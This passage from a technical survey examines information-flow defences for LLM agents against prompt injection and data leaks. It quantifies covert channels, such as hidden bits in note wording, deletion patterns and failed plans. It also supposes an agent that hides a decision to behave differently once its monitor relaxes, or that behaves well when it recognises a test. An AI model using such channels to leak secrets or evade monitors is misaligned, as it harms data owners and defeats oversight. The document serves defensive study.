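Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, extend this approach to agents that reuse earlier results. For each user request, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The software then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the plan if any step breaks the rules. Otherwise, it runs the plan unchanged.

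SPA also labels decisions. If a step in the plan runs only under some condition, everything in that step takes on the condition's label. A plan to fetch the headlines only if Smith will default would therefore fail the check, unless the company has cleared the website to receive confidential data.

SPA saves each result of a plan with its label, and restores the label whenever a later plan retrieves the result. The later planner sees only a description of each result, which an earlier planner wrote.

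To test this, Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into episodes of two to five requests, where later requests depended on earlier results. They used the small model GPT-5.4-nano.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | No | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | Yes | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | No | 62.5% | 0.3% |
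| Several requests | Yes | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning before reading anything provided almost all the protection, and the labels added little that this benchmark could measure. The remaining 0.2% attack success rate, about two of 949 attack runs, may not reflect real successes, because AgentDojo counted two runs as successful attacks although SPA had rejected their plans.

The labels reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, mainly because many plans passed untrusted data to tools that required trusted data. Labels for secrecy alone might have a larger or smaller effect. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that the attack hardly tests instructions that lie dormant in memory, where lasting labels should matter most.

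### Each release has to be counted

An agent that works with confidential data usually has to release something, even if only whether it finished the job. Declassification is the deliberate, permitted release of information derived from labelled data. The counting bound applies to each release, so a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit and a choice from 16 options at most 4 bits.

Limiting each answer is not enough if the planner can keep sending questions. Suppose Smith's bank balance is hidden from the planner, but the planner can send the second model yes-or-no questions about it. It can find any whole-dollar balance below $1,048,576 in 20 questions by halving the range each time. The company therefore has to limit the total number of bits released about each secret. As with the 9-bit form, though, even a low total does not protect a one-bit fact such as the default.

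APPA, a system described by Kravchenko and colleagues, makes such releases easy to repeat. The agent can start a disposable copy of itself, called a child branch, to read restricted data. The child takes on the strict label and returns one value from a fixed list, and the parent's label doesn't change. If the list has eight values, each child can return up to three bits, so 100 children can return up to 300, almost as many as the free-form note could hide in a night. APPA labels the returned value and requires a new approval before the parent exports it to someone who isn't allowed to read it. But once the parent has read the value, the parent could hide it in the wording of a note that carries only the parent's own label.

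APPA also lets a person, a fixed rule or another model approve a blocked action. Each approval covers only that exact action. This limits the number of releases but not how much information each one carries. Someone who approves a 500-word note for publication may also release 325 hidden bits.

Some tools read and release data in a single call, so the software has to check the label before the call runs. One of APPA's test tools reads a confidential ledger and e-mails it to an outside recipient. Checking only the agent's current label would let the call through, because the agent has not read the ledger yet. APPA instead computes the label the call would produce and blocks the call. In tests that included simulated office work, agents protected by APPA kept 64.2% to 91% of their usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes.

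A failed plan can also release a bit that nobody meant to declassify. Girrens and Wang write that SPA saves results after a plan runs successfully, and that a plan stops if a step tries to read a field inside an empty value. Judging by that description, a planner could write a plan that fails only if Smith will default. A later planner would learn the answer from whether the results exist, just as it could learn from the gap that a blocked note leaves in the store.

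### Leaks through what the agent leaves alone

Labels on text also miss information that an agent reveals through its actions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) had an attacker fill a shared page with real and invented records about a person, then ask the agent to clean up the page. The agent refused to delete the real records, so the attacker learned which ones were real. If a page has 20 records, the pattern of deletions can carry up to 20 bits, even though the agent writes no text.

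The FlowSeal defence labels each sensitive record with its owner. Software outside the model's context intercepts every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent recognises that privacy is at stake. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack extracted 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent with an earlier defence and none from one with FlowSeal. Across all the tests, FlowSeal kept leakage to 0–3.3%. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative.

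FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record. This model runs separately from the conversation, so the attacker can't use the conversation to stop the check. But like any monitor that judges outputs by their meaning, it could miss a protected record that an agent had written in a private code.

### The theorems behind PerMIT

In PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, the main model can't read untrusted content until a person or another model approves it. A second model searches the stored content and returns a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the text. If the main model calls a tool that would use the text, the software first shows the reviewer the exact text.

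They prove two theorems about this arrangement. Under the first, Action Integrity, every value that reaches a sensitive tool, such as one that sends e-mail, is either something the user typed or the exact text that the user approved for that tool.

The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same starting point, typed inputs, random choices and schedule. Their untrusted content may differ in any way. Let DT be the complete record of what the software displayed and how the approver decided, and let Beh be everything the main model did. Then

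DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

This is a form of noninterference with untrusted content in place of the secret. That content can influence the main model only by changing what the software displays or what the approver decides.

The second theorem holds only if PerMIT closes several channels of the kind that a shared resource matrix reveals. If the main model requests an entry that does not exist, it gets the same kind of reply as when it requests one it may not read. An empty search looks the same as a failed one. PerMIT treats a tool's error message, such as "disk full", as untrusted content, so the model receives only a handle. The theorems do not cover timing or whether an operation finishes, so the time a search takes might still leak information to the model.

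The program Lean 4 has checked both proofs for the single-user version. Jiang and colleagues provide the files only on request until the paper is published. They caution that a proof about a formal model does not show that the software in use follows the model.

In tests with the attack from *Trojan Hippo*, no attacks succeeded when a language model was the approver, but up to 10% succeeded when the approver accepted everything. The theorems depend on good approvals, which they can't ensure. When each main model approved its own requests, the harmonic mean of the seven capabilities was between 79% and 90%, compared with zero under the policy of permanent labels.

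The main model can also reuse approved text without asking the user again. If a user has approved one address and eight short messages for the e-mail tool, the model can send any of the eight to that address, and its choice of message can carry 3 bits.

### If the planner itself wants to hide something

Much of this work assumes an outside adversary who plants instructions or asks manipulative questions. A planner that tries to hide content is a harder case, and only some of the papers cover it.

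| System | What the paper assumes about the model | What still holds against a planner that hides content | What such a planner could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | It is trusted | The software blocks direct copying of labelled data | Its choice of tools |
| SPA | Misaligned goals are out of scope | The software checks every plan | Its descriptions of stored results |
| PerMIT | It may follow any strategy | Every value sent to a sensitive tool needs approval | Its own notes, and its choice among approved texts |
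| FlowSeal | It would not leak on purpose | The software intercepts every write | Codes that the checking model does not recognise |
| APPA | It is untrusted | Releases that break the label rules need an approval within preset limits | Many small results, and timing |

The basic label checks work against any planner because they run in ordinary software that the model can't override. The formal argument for FIDES treats the model as an arbitrary function, so it doesn't assume good intentions. But Costa and colleagues also consider a looser policy that permits an otherwise forbidden release when only trusted data influenced the decision, on the assumption that the release is then intentional. If the planner is the adversary, the release may well reflect the planner's intention rather than the user's.

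PerMIT and APPA make the most cautious assumptions about the model, but neither offers noninterference for secrets. PerMIT's theorems are about trust. By default, its main model may write its own search terms for tools that only look up data, so it could put confidential information it has read into a search. Kravchenko and colleagues state that APPA guarantees authorised and recorded releases, "not general noninterference for arbitrary agent systems".

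The company with the nightly agent therefore gets its strongest guarantee of secrecy by keeping separate stores with no releases between them. It can then add releases one at a time and count the bits each one lets through.

### Why labels do not catch hidden state

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent decides to change its behaviour once the monitor stops reading the notes closely, and hides this decision in the wording of its note. The decision comes from the model's weights and what the agent has noticed about the monitor, not from Smith's file or any other labelled secret. Wednesday's session is allowed to read everything in Tuesday's note, so the software correctly lets the note through.

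Noninterference does not rule out hidden state, because it only restricts how the observer's view O(h, l) changes with the secret h. If the agent would hide the same decision whatever Smith's file contained, then O(h, l) is the same for every h, and the system satisfies the definition even though it carries hidden state every night.

Hiding data from the planner does not help either, because the planner can still send messages of its own. In SPA, the planner describes each stored result in its own words for later planners to read. Girrens and Wang treat these descriptions as trusted because the planner writes them without seeing any results. This keeps secrets and planted instructions out of the descriptions, but the planner can still hide its own messages in them. At the assumed 0.5 hidden bits per token, a 20-token description could carry 10 bits. PerMIT likewise lets the main model write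 notes and read them back as ordinary text.

The company could label everything the agent thinks up so that later sessions are not cleared to read it. The agent would then have no usable notes, which brings back Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless.

A label that records who wrote an entry can still limit what hidden state does. PerMIT labels the agent's own notes as written by the agent, and a note with this label can't authorise a value for a sensitive tool. Louck's system lets an agent's notes inform its answers but not authorise a payment or a data transfer. Under either rule, Tuesday's note can't by itself get the customer file sent to a new address. It can still influence which permitted actions Wednesday's session takes and how carefully the session works.

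## Can hidden influence be found by running the agent more than once?

The company cannot tell from a single note what the agent would have written if the customer file had been different, but it can find out by running the session again with another file. It can also test a note for hidden state by rewording it, running the next session with each version, and comparing what the agent does.

Running several copies of an agent can keep a secret out of public notes altogether, but it takes extra computation, and nothing in the public notes can be based on the file that holds the secret. Reruns give only statistical evidence of hidden state. That evidence is stronger the more often the hidden content changes what the agent does, but it is poor if the agent recognises the test.

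### Why one run is not enough

Two agents each leave the note "status 7" tonight. One picks a digit at random every night. The other writes the last digit of Smith's credit score, which is 7. A monitor can't identify the leaking agent from tonight's run alone. If the company changes the score so that it ends in 4 and runs both agents many times, the random agent still writes each digit about a tenth of the time, while the leaking agent always writes "status 4".

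In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994), McLean proved that no rule that judges runs one at a time can separate systems that leak a secret from systems that don't. He starts with a system in which every secret input can occur with every public output, so the output reveals nothing about the secret. He then keeps only the runs in which the output repeats the secret. The resulting system leaks the whole secret, but each of its runs is also a run of the first system, so any rule that checks single runs and accepts the first system must also accept the second.

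Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows what this means for monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if whether a run breaks it doesn't depend on other runs, so it can't enforce noninterference exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send messages after it reads a file. The ban on writing to the public store after reading confidential data is also stricter than noninterference, so it blocks some harmless runs, such as one that only tries to record the spreadsheet bug.

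In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs are enough to show that a program violates some versions of noninterference. Other requirements take more runs to refute. In one of their examples, a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its runs, so exposing a violation may take k runs. An agent that spreads a message over several nights poses a similar problem.

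The two-run test does not suit an agent that picks its words partly at random, because its notes would differ between runs even if it leaked nothing. Comparing only which notes are possible can miss leaks. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Suppose it picks each of these three options a third of the time. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, but the program outputs 1 in two thirds of runs when the secret is 1 and in one third when the secret is 0. If both secrets are equally likely, each run leaks about 0.08 bits.

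The company therefore has to compare probabilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a small programming language for agents and machine-checked proofs of its security, defines noninterference in terms of probabilities because language models behave randomly.

### One copy for each security level

A company can also prevent the leak without detecting it. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that exact detection of violations is impossible both before a program runs and while it runs. Methods that aim to leave harmless programs unchanged instead alter the way programs run, and all the known ones run several copies. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, introduced this approach in 2010. It works as follows:

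1. The software runs one copy of the program for each security level.
2. Each copy receives the real inputs that its level may read, and dummy values in place of the rest.
3. Each copy may produce output only at its own level. The software discards anything it tries to output elsewhere.
4. If a copy needs an input from a lower level, and fetching it would have an effect outside, it waits for the lower copy to fetch the input and then reuses it.

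With one public and one confidential store, the nightly job needs two copies of the agent:

| | Public copy | Confidential copy |
|---|---|---|
| Customer file | A made-up file | Smith's file |
| Earlier notes | Public notes | Public and confidential notes |
| Public websites | Fetches pages | Reuses the pages that the public copy fetched |
| Writes to | The public store | The confidential store |

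The public copy never receives anything from Smith's file, so the public note can't depend on the file, however the agent writes it. This also stops an agent from signalling a default by fetching the day's headlines, because only the public copy contacts the website, and it has no information about whether Smith will default.

The guarantee also covers leaks through how long a program runs and whether it finishes, provided the public copy never waits for the confidential one. *The LLMbda Calculus* does not cover leaks through whether a program finishes. Devriese and Piessens proved their result only for a simple language without random choices. They saw no fundamental obstacle to extending it, but expected a formal proof to be a considerable challenge.

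The made-up file must not be derived from the real one. Smith's file with the names and figures blacked out would still reveal its length to the public copy.

### What the guarantee costs

Devriese and Piessens ran two copies of each JavaScript program on a computer with two processor cores. Running the copies one after the other at least doubled the running time on most benchmarks. Running them side by side increased the time by 2% to 25% and memory use by 50% to 100%. For an agent, the main cost is running the model, so two copies would cost about twice as much as one. A session that handled ten clients' files, with a separate store for each client and one for public notes, would need eleven copies.

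The company also loses useful public notes. The public copy worked on a made-up client, so it can't record for the next public session that Smith's case is finished. That information can go only into the confidential store, unless the company decides to release it. In *Secure Multi-Execution*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld developed a version of the method that allows declassification, but the company would still have to count the bits in each release.

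This method preserves more than strict labels do in one respect. If the made-up file contains dates, the public copy may encounter the spreadsheet bug itself and can then record it in the public store.

The copies can also help detect leaks. Devriese and Piessens describe TightLip, an earlier system that runs a look-alike process on a version of a file without its confidential data. TightLip compares the two processes' requests to the operating system. After the first difference, further comparison means little, so TightLip has to treat all later output as sensitive. Two copies of an agent would probably differ within a few words even if neither leaked anything. Giving both copies the same seed would not prevent this, because different files change the token probabilities.

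Like labels, separate copies do nothing about hidden state that doesn't come from the customer file.

### Rerunning agents to catch planted instructions

Researchers have used reruns to detect instructions that outsiders plant in the data an agent reads. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools. The second run still receives everything the tools returned in the first. If both runs make a similar tool call, the data probably prompted it, so MELON raises an alarm.

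The agent may act on a planted instruction sooner in the rerun, where it has no other task. MELON therefore keeps a list of the tool calls from the rerun and compares each new call in the original run with the whole list. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a version that also used a defensive prompt let 0.32% of attacks succeed and had a utility score of 68.72%. MELON requires a second call to the model at each step.

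*AttriGuard* (2026) replays the agent's earlier steps with the user's request unchanged but the data's control over the agent weakened. It carries out a tool call only if a similar call appears in the replay.

A company could treat a stored note as data of this kind. If it replaces the next session's task with a neutral prompt and the session still sends the same e-mail, the note is probably the cause. But this test would miss hidden state that changes only how the session does its task, for instance by making it check a client's figures less often.

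### Comparing the original note with a rewritten one

The company can look for that kind of influence by keeping the task fixed and changing only the wording of the note. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses a similar design for planted instructions. It holds the trusted instruction fixed, changes the untrusted data and checks whether a protected action changes.

A second model first rewords the note without changing its meaning. The company then runs the next session many times with the original note and many times with the reworded one. The task, files and tools stay the same, and the tools are simulated, so no run can send a real e-mail. In each run, the software records behaviour that the company decided beforehand to track, such as whether the session skips a check.

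The company should use the sampling settings of a real session and a new random seed for each run, so that each run is an independent sample of what the session might do. Reusing one seed would mostly reproduce the same run.

If the session skips the check in 50% of runs with the original note and 10% with the rewritten one, about two dozen runs with each should reveal the difference. The test can't detect a message that survives the rewriting, such as one encoded in the choice of facts, because both versions of the note carry it.

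### How many runs does the test need?

Rarer effects need many more runs. Suppose the hidden content makes the session send the customer file to an outside address in a fraction p of runs, and the session never does this otherwise. The chance of missing the behaviour in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

With p = 1%, this gives 299 runs.

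| How often the note has the effect | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

After 299 runs without the behaviour, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But if the notes caused it in 0.9% of runs, a job that runs every night would still have a 96% chance of at least one leak in a year.

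The table applies only to behaviour that never occurs without the hidden content. If a session sometimes skips a check anyway, the company has to compare two rates, p₁ and p₂. For a 95% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of runs with each version is roughly

n ≈ 10.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If the session skips the check in 10% of runs with the rewritten note and 11% with the original, the company needs about 20,300 runs with each version to detect the difference. The hidden content affects 1% of runs, as in the 299-run example, but here the company can't tell which ones.

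### When innocent wording changes behaviour

Language models respond to differences in wording that carry no hidden message. A session might check the figures less often after reading that a client "asked for" more time than after reading that the client "requested" it. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists both robustness and information flow among the requirements that can't be judged from a single run. Comparing two notes can show that the wording matters, but not whether the cause is a hidden message or the model's ordinary sensitivity to wording.

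Running the agent more times does not solve this problem. If innocent rewording raises the rate of skipped checks from 10% to 12%, a test with 20,000 runs of each version will almost certainly raise an alarm. The rewriter can also cause false alarms by changing a fact, as the harsh paraphraser did with annual expenses in the loan experiment.

The company can measure the agent's ordinary sensitivity to wording by testing the original note alongside 19 rewrites, for 20 versions in total. If the original is just another way of writing the same thing, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the highest rate of skipped checks, so an alarm that goes off only when it does has a false-alarm rate of 5%. At 1,000 runs per version, testing a single note takes 20,000 runs.

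This calculation assumes that the original differs from the rewrites only by chance, but the agent wrote the original and another model wrote the rewrites. A session may respond differently to text in its own model's style even if the text has no hidden content.

Testing for many kinds of behaviour also adds false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, an innocent note has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. The company can use a stricter threshold for each test, but it then needs more runs to detect a real effect.

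### Rare triggers

The figure of 299 runs is valid only if the test inputs resemble those of real sessions. Hidden content may have an effect only in a particular situation, such as when a client's e-mail mentions an audit. If the company reruns the same night's task 299 times and no e-mail in it mentions an audit, none of the runs will show the effect.

If one real task in 1,000 mentions an audit, and the note changes the session's behaviour in half of those cases, the effect appears in 0.05% of runs. The company would need 5,990 runs with randomly chosen tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trigger is a particular 20-bit reference number and the company tries numbers at random, it would need about 3.1 million runs for the same chance, even if the note always has its effect when the number appears.

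The company can do better by guessing likely triggers. It can include e-mails about audits in the test, tell the agent that the monitor is offline, or give it simulated permission to contact outsiders. A good guess could expose the behaviour in a few runs. But if the guesses are wrong, the tests don't rule out triggers that the company didn't consider. *PACE* (2026), a defence that checks agents' tool calls, has a similar problem with skills and tool descriptions. Security depends on how the agent behaves in every context, and no audit of a skill can list all of those behaviours.

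### An agent that recognises the test

An agent may also behave well because it recognises a test, for instance from simulated tools or a task it has seen before. Suppose a note would change behaviour in 1% of real sessions, but the agent recognises 90% of test runs and behaves normally in those. The rate in testing falls to 0.1%, so the company needs 2,995 runs instead of 299 for a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once. If the agent recognises every test run, no number of runs will reveal the effect.

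Using recorded inputs from real sessions makes a test harder for the agent to recognise. The company could also test during real work, where there are no simulated tools for the agent to notice. Each night, its software would choose at random whether the next session loads the original note or a rewritten one.

This takes a long time with one agent, because each night provides only one run. At a rate of 1%, the company needs 299 nights with the original notes. If it uses them every other night, the test takes about 598 nights, or 20 months. With 100 agents doing similar work, it takes about six nights. Each agent has different notes, so the result describes the notes as a group and can't rule out hidden influence in any particular agent's notes. The original notes can do real harm during the test, so the company should first remove any permissions the agents don't need.
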